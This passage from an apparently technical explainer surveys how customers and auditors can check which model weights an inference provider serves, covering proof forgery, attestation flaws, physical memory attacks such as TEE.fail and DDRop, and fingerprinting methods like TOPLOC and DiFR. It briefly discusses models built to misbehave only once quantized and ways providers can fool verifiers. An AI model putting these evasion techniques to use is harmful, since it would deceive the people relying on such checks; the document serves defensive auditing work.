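Complete hashing doesn't stop a provider from retrying with new salts until the questions are favourable, which is why Song allows for so many attempts. Solberg also makes each attempt take more computation. Before the last set of questions, the provider must find a number whose hash meets a condition that about one number in a billion satisfies. A cheat must repeat this search for every attempt, while an honest provider needs only one attempt per proof. Sable's error bound of 2^−103 includes this work.

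*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack that works even if the software hashes everything it should. It applies to a widely used family of sumcheck-based proofs, and the attacker must choose the program whose output is being proved. The attacker writes a program that computes r as it runs, by calculating the proof's own commitment and hash. The program then adds an error to its output that cancels out at exactly that r. With r = 2, adding (2, 1) to the output changes the combined value by −2 + 2 = 0. The program actually outputs (26, 14), but the attacker can prove that it outputs (24, 13).

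The attack needs no weakness in the hash function, because the program runs it. The three researchers also showed how to turn any program into one that computes the same function but allows such a forgery. An auditor who tests only what a program does would not notice the difference.

A standard language model is a much harder target because its architecture is fixed. The provider can't add a hashing routine, so it would have to find weights that make the layers calculate BLAKE2b exactly, and that hash would depend on a commitment to the same weights. The risk is greater if the provider supplies its own computation graph or uses a general system that proves arbitrary programs. An auditor can reduce the risk by insisting on a published architecture. Another defence is a hash that takes more consecutive steps than the program can perform. The auditor can also supply fresh random bits after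 the provider has committed, since no program can predict them.

Poseidon needs particular care because its simple equations also make it easier to build into a malicious program than SHA-256 or BLAKE2b. Researchers have hardly explored attacks on this use of Poseidon, so the lack of a known break isn't strong evidence that it is safe.

### Mistakes in the verifier

Cheating can also succeed when the software leaves out a check. Axiom, a company that builds tools for proving the results of ordinary programs, warns that a missing equation can let a dishonest prover certify a wrong hash, and that unit tests cannot find such a gap. In the rounding example, if a programmer forgets to limit q, every test with honest numbers still passes, because an honest provider always supplies q = 5. Only a test with a forged value, such as 69, will reveal the problem. Song therefore tested FlashProve-Next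 with 14 kinds of cheating. It caught all of them, but such tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of.

Mathematical proofs about the software can go further. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so they provide a faster one in C++ for everyday use, which has no such proof. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but this comparison has the same weakness as other tests.

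Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether it is the right theorem. Help Net Security reports that the FlashProve team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. The prover has no formal proof. A bug in it shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could reveal the weights, for instance if the prover reuses random numbers meant to hide them.

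"Verified" can also mean less than it suggests. The Ethereum Foundation discusses a Lean proof covering 62 processor instructions for SP1, a system that proves the results of ordinary programs. Its developers described the result as "correctness", but the foundation considers "soundness" more accurate, and a sound system may still fail to produce a proof for an honest user.

Writing Lean proofs used to take experts a long time, and AI models now do part of the work. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, had Anthropic's model formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to existing proof systems. The original thirty-page argument had not been peer-reviewed. Dalal regarded the formalisation as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not as a replacement for peer review.

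The assumptions behind these proofs can fail. Security arguments for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash as a random function that no program can calculate, and the 2025 attack works because real hash functions are programs. The mathematics usually doesn't cover physical leaks either. Anthropic's technical report warns, according to Infobae, that the time taken to generate a proof could reveal information about the weights, and the current version of FlashProve does nothing to prevent this.

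## Measuring the weights inside attested hardware

A provider can use its hardware to give evidence of which weights it is running when a cryptographic proof for every reply is impractical. Some server processors can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates even from the machine's operator. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded there. The model runs in its usual floating-point form, and one attestation can cover many replies. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and anyone who can open the server's case.

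### From the chip to the weights

The evidence starts with a private key inside the chip. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key, much as Sigstore certifies a publisher's key. When the machine starts, each stage of the software hashes the next one before handing control to it, a process called measured boot. The hardware keeps the result in a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

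R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next component)).

If the firmware loads an altered operating system, it adds that system's digest to the register before the system's first instruction runs. The altered system can add more digests, but it can't make the register match the expected value without breaking the hash function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes this method with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds such registers and signs their values. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect whole virtual machines, measure a machine's starting contents in a similar way.

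The measured software must include a digest of the weights, or code that checks one. The client can then compare the signed measurement M with a reference value computed from published software.

The machine includes a fresh random number from the client, the challenge, in its statement, so the provider can't reuse an old one. That still leaves room for a provider to keep one honest machine, forward every challenge to it, and answer customers from another. To prevent this, the protected software creates a pair of connection keys when it starts and keeps the private one in its own memory. The chip then signs the public one along with everything else:

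statement = Sign(M, firmware version, H(challenge ‖ connection key)).

The client encrypts its prompt to that connection key, so only software that holds the private key can read it.

Current protocols don't fully tie the attestation statement to the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of doing so. None of them prevented relay attacks, in which the client verifies a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data to a malicious one. The protocol focuses on which software is running, not which server the client meant to reach. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp is among the affected systems.

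### How Tinfoil checks weights as they load

Measured boot has a gap where weights are concerned, because the machine reads them from disk after it has started and recorded its measurement. Tinfoil published a way to close this gap in February 2026:

1. Tinfoil downloads a fixed version of a model from Hugging Face and packs it into a read-only disk image. Anyone who repeats the steps gets the same image.
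2. It builds a Merkle tree over the image's 4,096-byte blocks.
3. It puts the root into the kernel command line, a short text of settings that the operating system reads at startup. The measurement includes this text, so it depends on the root.
4. When the inference software reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes each block and follows the tree up to the root. If a digest doesn't match, the software gets a read error instead of the data.

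Each block of the tree holds 128 digests. A 140-gigabyte image has about 34.2 million data blocks, and the four tree levels above them have roughly 267,000, 2,087, 17 and 1 blocks. Checking a data block therefore takes at most five hashes, and usually fewer, because the kernel can cache tree blocks it has already checked.

Unlike a signature check after the download, dm-verity also catches changes that the host makes to the disk later. Tinfoil found that loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the checks. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so it doesn't slow the model's replies but can't detect later changes to the weights.

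The method also works for secret weights. Customers see only the root and can confirm that it stays the same. A developer who doesn't want Tinfoil to see the weights can encrypt the disk and give the key only to an attested machine.

### "A hash of whatever they want"

In a thread about Tinfoil's design on the forum Hacker News, *How an inference provider can prove they're not serving a quantized model*, one commenter asked what stops a provider from giving customers "a hash of whatever they want". The thread contains several versions of this objection, which would be correct if the provider simply gave customers the root hash.

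In attested hardware, the chip signs a measurement that covers both the root hash of the weights and the kernel that contains dm-verity, and the client receives this signed measurement. To load different weights, the provider has to change the root hash or disable dm-verity's check, and either change produces a different measurement. The provider can write the expected measurement into its own statement, but can't sign that statement with the chip's key.

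Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier example, serves its model Heron this way. A client that knows the correct measurement would get these results:

| What the provider does | Signature | Challenge | Measurement | Connection key | Client's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves Heron as promised | Valid | Fresh | Matches | Matches | Accept |
| Puts another model's root in the configuration | Valid | Fresh | Differs | Matches | Reject |
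| Keeps the root but removes dm-verity | Valid | Fresh | Differs | Matches | Reject |
| Sends a statement that another machine made last month | Valid | Old | Matches | Differs | Reject |
| Forwards the challenge to an honest machine and answers from another | Valid | Fresh | Matches | Differs | Reject |
| Signs a false statement with a key extracted from a chip | Valid | Fresh | Matches | Matches | Accept |

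The client also has to check that the attested model is the one it requested. *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that tests providers' attestations every day, describes a client that made this check on the provider NEAR AI. On 5 May 2026, the client requested DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the service had silently substituted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

### Adding the graphics processor

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) or other accelerators, which the CPU's measurement doesn't cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include them. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own TEE and can sign their own statements. Software in the CPU's TEE can check the GPU's statement, then send the weights and prompts to the GPU over an encrypted channel. An accelerator without these features has to be treated as an extension of the CPU's TEE, and the surrounding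 system must protect the connection between the two.

The client can check both statements itself, or check only the CPU's and rely on the measured software running on the CPU to reject an unsuitable GPU. Either way, the two statements must be tied to the same session, for instance by including the same challenge. Otherwise a provider could present a genuine statement from a GPU in another machine.

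### Releasing weights only to approved machines

A developer can also use attestation to decide which machines may decrypt its weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes research on such a system. The weights stay encrypted until a small program, the loader, decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator. A separate keyserver gives the loader the decryption key only after checking the TPM's measurement. Most of the inference software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. The loader accepts only programs that a build server has signed, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them.

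Anthropic calls this design "just a sketch" and says it is too early to predict what it will offer. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. The design mainly protects Anthropic from thieves. If Anthropic runs the keyserver, customers learn little about which weights it approved, but it is exploring keyservers run by independent parties.

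The Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is for developers whose weights run on a customer's machines. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains how the protected software gets the decryption key. The software requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, then returns a CPU attestation, and a GPU attestation if the developer requires one, that ties the challenge to the software's measurement and a transport key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the decryption key so that only that software can use it.

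OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but its 91 public tests check the protocol's logic with made-up root certificates and leave out the cryptographic verification of GPU statements. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests shows that the reference code follows its own rules, but a developer still needs a separate test on the machine that will hold the weights.

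### What a correct measurement can miss

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, points out that attestation proves which code was loaded, not that the code is correct. The measured software may let an administrator log in and change the weights, or it may load other software that nobody measured.

In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) audited Venice, a service that offers encrypted access to models, and found that its attestation statement covered neither the serving software nor the weights. The gateway built its code at startup from a stored cache, so the measurement didn't identify the exact program. Someone could also have installed a login key with full administrator rights without the statement showing it. Bednar still considers the attestation much better evidence about privacy than a promise not to keep logs, but it provides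 very little evidence about which weights Venice uses.

*Is private inference real yet?* reports a similar weakness at RedPill, where models ran on a development version of the operating system that let the operator log in. Here the measurement included the login program, so a client could find that the measurement matched the expected value while the operator still had full control. Somebody has to read the measured code and decide whether it is acceptable. The website also notes that one published verifier read the signed results from NVIDIA's and Intel's checking services without verifying their signatures.

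Settings supplied by the host can be another gap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, describes hardware tables that the host passes to the operating system at startup. These tables can contain code, and researchers have used them to reach encrypted memory. The post's author works at Ritual, a company building a network on attested hardware, and criticises Google's cloud for not publishing signed reference values for the tables.

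Reference values are also weak evidence if only the provider can produce them. Google publishes its startup firmware and signs the measurements, but according to the post, outsiders can't rebuild the firmware from source, so they can confirm that a machine runs the file Google intended but not what the file does. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes a technical brief on Google's Private AI Compute service, which checks its own nodes against "internal reference values". This protects Google against a compromised node but doesn't help an outsider who suspects Google. To check the provider, outsiders need source code that anyone can build into the same measured file, and a public log of changes to the accepted measurement.

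Old firmware can make an otherwise correct statement worthless. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack, disclosed by ETH Zurich researchers in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. It required no physical access and had a 100% success rate. AMD has issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that uses only software and can also forge reports. An earlier flaw, StackWarp, let a host run its own code inside protected machines. AMD released fixes in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

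Clients should therefore refuse statements from firmware below a minimum version. AMD uses a different signing key for each version, so a machine running old firmware can't produce a valid signature for a newer one. This protection has failed on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only method for extracting the secret from which the chip derives these keys. Anyone with that secret can sign a statement that gives a newer version than the machine is running, so clients have good reason to reject Milan processors altogether.

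### Physical attacks

Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks that require physical access to a server's memory connection. The table gives their approximate cost and effect.

| Attack | Published | Platforms | Equipment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Signing key extracted in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Intel and AMD with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Secrets extracted from protected memory |
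| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Signing keys extracted, in about 15 minutes |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $200 | Measurement replaced on TDX, more limited effect on SEV-SNP |

The weaknesses are in how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. DDRop instead exploits the processor's inability to detect when it reads an older value rather than the latest one, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Correcting either weakness requires new hardware.

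Intel and AMD have repeatedly said that attacks on the memory connection fall outside what these products are designed to resist. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports the same response to DDRop.

This exclusion matters a great deal when the suspect is the provider. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the same company usually houses the servers and runs the software that controls the virtual machines. The design assumes that this company may misuse the software but won't tamper with the hardware. If the provider owns the servers, a customer who fears it is secretly serving a cheaper model has little reason to trust it not to tamper with them. The equipment for tampering costs less than many companies spend on inference in a day.

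A forged statement passes every check because the client can only test whether the signature matches the certified public key, not where the statement was signed. Someone with the private key can choose any measurement, add the client's challenge and their own connection key, and sign the result on an ordinary computer. The forum post reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX statement with nonsensical measurements, and it still received Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate".

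GPU attestation doesn't protect against forged CPU attestation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail team used extracted CPU keys to compromise NVIDIA's system and run AI workloads without any TEE protection. The client relies on protected CPU software to connect it to the right GPU, and if the CPU statement is forged, the client has no evidence that this software exists. On TDX, an attacker using DDRop doesn't need to extract a key, because the chip itself signs the false measurement.

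### Controls that remain

Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key once they know about it. Intel updated its revocation lists after TEE.fail demonstrated a bot that produced fake statements with a genuine key. A client with an old copy of the list still accepts those statements, so clients need to fetch the current one. Auditors can also look for a chip that appears to answer more requests than one machine could. But a careful provider who extracts its own keys and tells nobody may never trigger a revocation.

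Another control is evidence of who has the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that Intel's and AMD's statements don't show where a server is, and proposes matching them with a TPM statement signed by the cloud company. *TEE Anchor* similarly adds an organisation's endorsement. According to the forum post, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds already sign statements that identify them as the operator, but Google's did not do so for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines when the post was written. Intel has specified a way for any hosting company to endorse the processors it hosts, but the software for it had not yet shipped. A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a particular company has particular machines.

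These endorsements are useful only if the signer is independent of the company whose model is under suspicion. A developer that rents servers from a large cloud company would need an insider's help to open one. A developer with its own data centre would be endorsing itself, so an auditor might require it to serve the model from another company's data centre. Several blockchain networks responded to the 2025 attacks by admitting only approved operators, and a client can likewise accept only machines on an approved list.

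Having several independent operators run the same model makes a false reply easier to detect, because one honest operator's reply can reveal the discrepancy. But if the weights are secret, each additional operator gives thieves another place to steal them from.

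## Checking replies by recomputation and activation fingerprints

Several operators can expose each other's false replies because each of them holds the weights. Any other verifier who holds the weights can rerun a customer's request and compare the result with the reply, without a zero-knowledge proof or attested hardware. If the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can do this. If they are secret, the verifier has to be an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights, and customers have to trust the auditor's report. The auditor should first hash its copy and compare the digest with the developer's commitment, because it might otherwise check replies against the wrong model.

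Checking a reply usually takes less computation than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the whole reply can feed it in at once and get the model's predictions for every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second. Deciding whether the results match is harder, because honest reruns often differ slightly.

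### Why honest reruns differ

As with reordered weights, the order of the additions affects the rounded total. Suppose a machine rounds each result to three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then a total of 101.

A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of products to compute each value in a layer, and the order of addition can vary. A service usually processes many customers' requests together in a batch. A change in batch size changes the shape of the matrices, and the software may then choose a different kernel (a small GPU program) that splits the sums differently. Each generation of chips also has its own order of addition built into its circuits, and its own approximations for functions such as exponentials.

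These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two closely ranked words the model picks, which then changes the rest of the reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose its top-ranked token. More precise arithmetic reduces the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, 2025) describes software that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

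### Reproducing every bit

The variation is mostly predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran two widely used inference programs without modifying them and got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever the conditions were the same. A provider who wants its replies to be reproducible has to record five things:

1. the model of GPU;
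2. the exact weights, in the number format that the service uses;
3. how the provider divides the model among several GPUs;
4. the software versions and any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. In Cankaya's tests, neither the text of other customers' requests in the batch nor switching to another card of the same model made a difference.

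The exception is a kernel that uses atomic additions, in which parallel parts of the program add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found such kernels only in software for some models with integer weights. One quantized version of Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results with one kernel but not with another, so a provider can often avoid the problem by choosing a different kernel.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or other manufacturers' chips, and on some NVIDIA GPUs it can fail for texts shorter than about 250 tokens.

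When recomputation can reproduce results exactly, an ordinary hash is enough to compare them. The provider can publish the SHA-256 digest of the model's internal state at the last layer and last token as a cryptographic commitment, and the verifier can recompute it. A mismatch shows that something differed from the provider's record. The five items don't cover the random choice of words, so the provider also has to record the sampling settings and the random seed.

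Another solution is to use kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. An early set reduced throughput by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports very little overhead for its own. With these kernels, however, a verifier can no longer tell from the results whether the provider added unreported requests to a batch.

### TOPLOC

Many providers don't record all these details or don't want to disclose them, so other methods allow for rounding errors. TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), compares activations. The provider takes the model's last hidden states, the numbers from which it predicts the next token, and keeps the 128 largest values for every 32 tokens. Large values change little when the order of addition changes. Small values are less reliable because they are often what remains when two nearly equal numbers cancel, which is mostly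 rounding error.

Each value's position would take more space to store than the value itself. TOPLOC avoids storing positions by finding a polynomial that passes through the points given by these positions and values, and storing only its coefficients. Suppose the two largest values are 7 at position 2 and 3 at position 5. Modulo 101, the line 77 + 66x passes through both points, since 77 + 132 = 209 ≡ 7 and 77 + 330 = 407 ≡ 3. The provider stores 77 and 66. A verifier who finds the same two positions can recover both values, while one who finds a large value at position 4 gets 38, which is unrelated to the original data.

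For 128 points, the coefficients take 256 bytes and the modulus takes two, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Storing the hidden states would take 262 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 8B. The verifier recomputes the states, evaluates the polynomial at its own 128 positions, and rejects the reply if the differences exceed fixed limits.

TOPLOC's fingerprint is a similarity measure, although Ong and colleagues describe TOPLOC as a hashing scheme. The fingerprint uses only the largest values in the hidden states, so anyone can construct other hidden states with the same fingerprint. In tests on three models, with thousands of replies, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. These tests used ordinary substitutions, which are easier to detect than deliberate forgeries. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC, with its single set of limits for all models,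 did not detect small changes such as quantization. Ong and colleagues also list 8-bit inference among its limitations.

A provider can defeat any activation fingerprint by generating the reply with a cheaper model and then running the advertised model over the finished text. The fingerprint is correct because the activations do come from the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that such fingerprints show only that the advertised model could have processed the text, not that it generated it.

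### DiFR

DiFR checks which tokens the provider chose. A model calculates a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Most inference software then multiplies random noise by a setting called the temperature, adds the result to each logit, and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and verifier run the same model with the same random seed, they get the same noise, and only rounding can make them choose different tokens.

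Suppose three tokens have logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the logits gives 2.1, 2.4 and 0.2, so the verifier expects the second token, which has the highest total. If the provider returned the first token, the score for that position is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, and if it returned the third, the score is 2.2. Rounding could occasionally explain a small difference but is unlikely to explain a large one. The verifier caps very large scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

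This version, Token-DiFR, needs no fingerprint because the auditor uses the reply itself as evidence. It measures similarity and involves no commitment. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues report that it distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original with an AUC (area under the curve) above 0.999 after 300 tokens. The AUC is the probability that a random sample from the altered model scores higher than one from the honest model. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. At 0.999, about one pair in a thousand is ranked in the wrong order, but an auditor still has to choose a threshold and accept some false alarms.

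Detection is harder when the provider may use different kinds of GPU, because honest results then vary more. With two types of GPU and the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test still detected large changes but poorly distinguished a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0.

The choice of honest runs to compare against also matters. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested Token-DiFR on models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave once quantized. When the reference was the full-precision model, the test also flagged honest 4-bit versions. Comparing each model with an honest one at the same precision removed these false alarms and still caught every malicious model in the experiment.

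A second version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the hidden states by a random matrix to produce a short fingerprint. It detected 4-bit quantization with the same AUC after two tokens and sent 25 to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints. But like TOPLOC, it cannot check how the words were chosen.

At temperature zero the model adds no noise, so a customer can test any provider of an open model today without the provider's cooperation. With a recorded seed, *DiFR* also lets an auditor check old requests from a log. As with Sable, the provider must not be free to pick a convenient seed. These checks also help honest providers catch bugs. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks, even though some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

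### Hidden test tokens

A customer without the weights can use a related check if the provider runs the model on encrypted input. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) insert three test tokens at secret positions in the prompt in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. The model processes these tokens separately from the real text, and the customer compares their logits with a list prepared by a trusted party. This check also measures similarity. Rounding in an honest run changed the logits by a total of at most 10.91, while even one step of fine-tuning the model changed them by at least 471.

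A provider that can't identify the test tokens can still skip some of the prompt at random and hope that the skipped part contains none of them. If a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens and three test tokens, a provider that skips one token passes the check with probability 100/103, or 97%, but saves very little computation. A provider that skips half the tokens passes about one time in eight. Encryption also makes inference much slower, so the method mainly suits customers who already need encryption for privacy.

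### Random paths through a committed trace

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier with only a commitment to the weights can check part of the calculation. The provider puts the trace, which contains all the activations for a reply, into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier picks a random value in the output, and the provider opens it together with the activations and weights that produced it. The verifier repeats this one calculation, then picks one of those activations at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input.

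Checking isolated values throughout the network works less well than checking a path. Related models often have nearly the same activations in their early layers, so many random checks would find no difference. A path always includes the later layers, where the differences are larger, and ends at the customer's own prompt, which the provider can't change.

The Merkle roots are cryptographic commitments, but checking one path reveals a false reply only with some probability. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the risk of missing a substituted model is at most the sum of two probabilities: that two models with clearly different replies have similar traces, and that the path doesn't reveal the difference between the traces. But they estimated both from experiments on particular models, so the bound is only as reliable as those estimates.

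Anchuri and colleagues also prove a limit on every test that checks a single path. A provider can falsify one activation in a layer of 4,096 and calculate everything after it correctly. Only the check of that activation fails, and a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it. An auditor would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching this. At 3.4 megabytes per proof, that is roughly 40 gigabytes for one reply. They therefore leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

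The method's advantage is speed. For Llama-2-7B, committing to a trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to generate a proof with the older zero-knowledge system zkLLM on the same machine. However, each opening reveals some of the weights and activations, so a developer with a secret model can't offer the method to the public in this form.

### Committing to features

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) combines a commitment with a similarity measure. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features and their values. It puts these records into a Merkle tree and sends the root with the reply. The verifier chooses random positions for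 the provider to open and compares the features there with reference values from 96 test prompts. It rejects the session if the average difference, measured in units of normal variation, is above a threshold.

The commitment fixes the records but doesn't prove that they came from the model that wrote the reply. A provider can answer with a model that needs less computing and run the advertised one just to produce the features. Liu estimates that this would save only 3% of the running time, but measured it on a single system. Another provider might save much more, because a model can process a finished reply faster than it can generate one. A provider who wants to censor or bias replies might not mind the extra computing.

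Anchuri and colleagues and Liu both simulated providers who tried to forge their evidence. None of the attempts in the table passed.

| Method | Simulated provider | What it knew | Closest it came to passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random paths | Optimises false activations for Llama-2-7B | All the weights and the intended output | Average error of 0.373 over about 3.5 million paths, when a pass needs almost zero |
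| Random paths | Swaps the most and least likely tokens, then adjusts the activations | All the weights | Error of 0.031 |
| Features | Uses another model and translates its activations | Activations of both models on public texts | 12 times the threshold |
| Features | Fine-tunes a smaller model to imitate the advertised one | All 96 test prompts and their reference values | 2.8 times the threshold |
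| Features | Does the same, using the autoencoder to guide training | The references and the scoring rule | 3.3 times the threshold |
| Features | Invents features without running the advertised model | The references and the scoring rule | 29 times the threshold |

Liu could calculate the last row exactly because the score is an average over separate features. It gives the best possible forgery for any provider that invents one fixed set of features for this list of references. The other rows are measurements of particular attacks, and a stronger attack might do better. For example, the path test's simulated attackers tried to imitate an entire trace, but a provider who falsifies a single activation is far more likely to pass.

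Liu's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. None of the 112 honest runs exceeded the threshold, because Liu had set it at the highest score among them. Statistically, up to 2.6% of honest sessions could fail. The largest model in the tests had 9 billion weights, and Liu did not test providers that retrain the whole substitute model.

### Why the verifier should choose after the commitment

When the verifier checks only a sample of replies, the provider must commit to all the replies and their fingerprints before it learns which ones will be checked, as with a sample of layers. If the verifier announces in advance that it will check replies 1 to 60 of 1,000, the provider can use the advertised model for those and a cheaper one for the other 940, and it will pass every time.

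An earlier method, SVIP, asks the provider for a fingerprint only after it has sent the reply. A dishonest provider can therefore serve customers from a cheaper model and pass the verifier's requests to the advertised one. In Liu's comparison, all 11 simulated providers passed a check of this type but failed when they had to commit first. They were bound to pass the SVIP-type check because their fingerprints came from the genuine model. The commit-first check catches a provider only if it commits to the cheaper model's features, so one that runs both models for every reply can still pass.

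Special test questions have a similar weakness if the provider can recognise them, as Ong and colleagues point out for some older fingerprints. Sampling real customer requests avoids this, but the auditor then sees customers' private text. The commitment must also include every reply, or the provider could leave out the substituted ones. Customers can check that their own replies are in the Merkle tree.

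Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies this approach to agreements between rival states. Devices on the network cables record what enters and leaves a data centre, and the other side immediately receives signed hashes of the records. It later picks a random subset of the records to examine in a secure room. The design assumes that a cheating state wants to stay undetected, so the checks can miss some violations as long as they make the likely penalty larger than the benefit of cheating.

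### Tests that use only the text

An auditor without access to logits, seeds or fingerprints can still compare the text of replies. Model equality testing, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to Gao and colleagues, collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. It then measures how much replies differ within each group and between the groups, for instance by counting the positions at which two texts have different characters. If the differences are larger between groups than within them, the service is probably running another model. A related test by Zhu and colleagues takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, and checks whether the service's tokens rank among the copy's predictions as often as chance would suggest.

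Both tests compare overall patterns, so they can easily miss a provider that substitutes only some replies. If 5% of replies come from another model, the average difference between the groups is only 5% as large as after a complete switch. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the auditor needs about 400 times as many replies to detect the smaller difference. Cai and colleagues found this weakness in an audit of model substitution, which missed small shares of substituted replies.

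### How many replies to check

An auditor who can check each reply separately needs far fewer. If a share p of replies is false and the auditor checks k random ones, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false reply is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 5% and k = 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The total number of replies hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 60 checks are as informative for a service with a billion replies as for one with a hundred thousand.

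| Share of false replies | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even the rechecking in the last row takes little hardware. Cankaya calculates that rechecking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would occupy about three server processors. Imitating a GPU's rounding would require at least ten times as many.

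The formula assumes that checking a false reply always detects it. If checks detect only half of the false replies, 60 checks have a 78% chance (1 − 0.975^60) of finding at least one. Short replies may give Token-DiFR too little evidence, since its best result took 300 tokens. Combining several replies into one score helps if the provider always cheats, but it hides an occasional substitution among honest replies.

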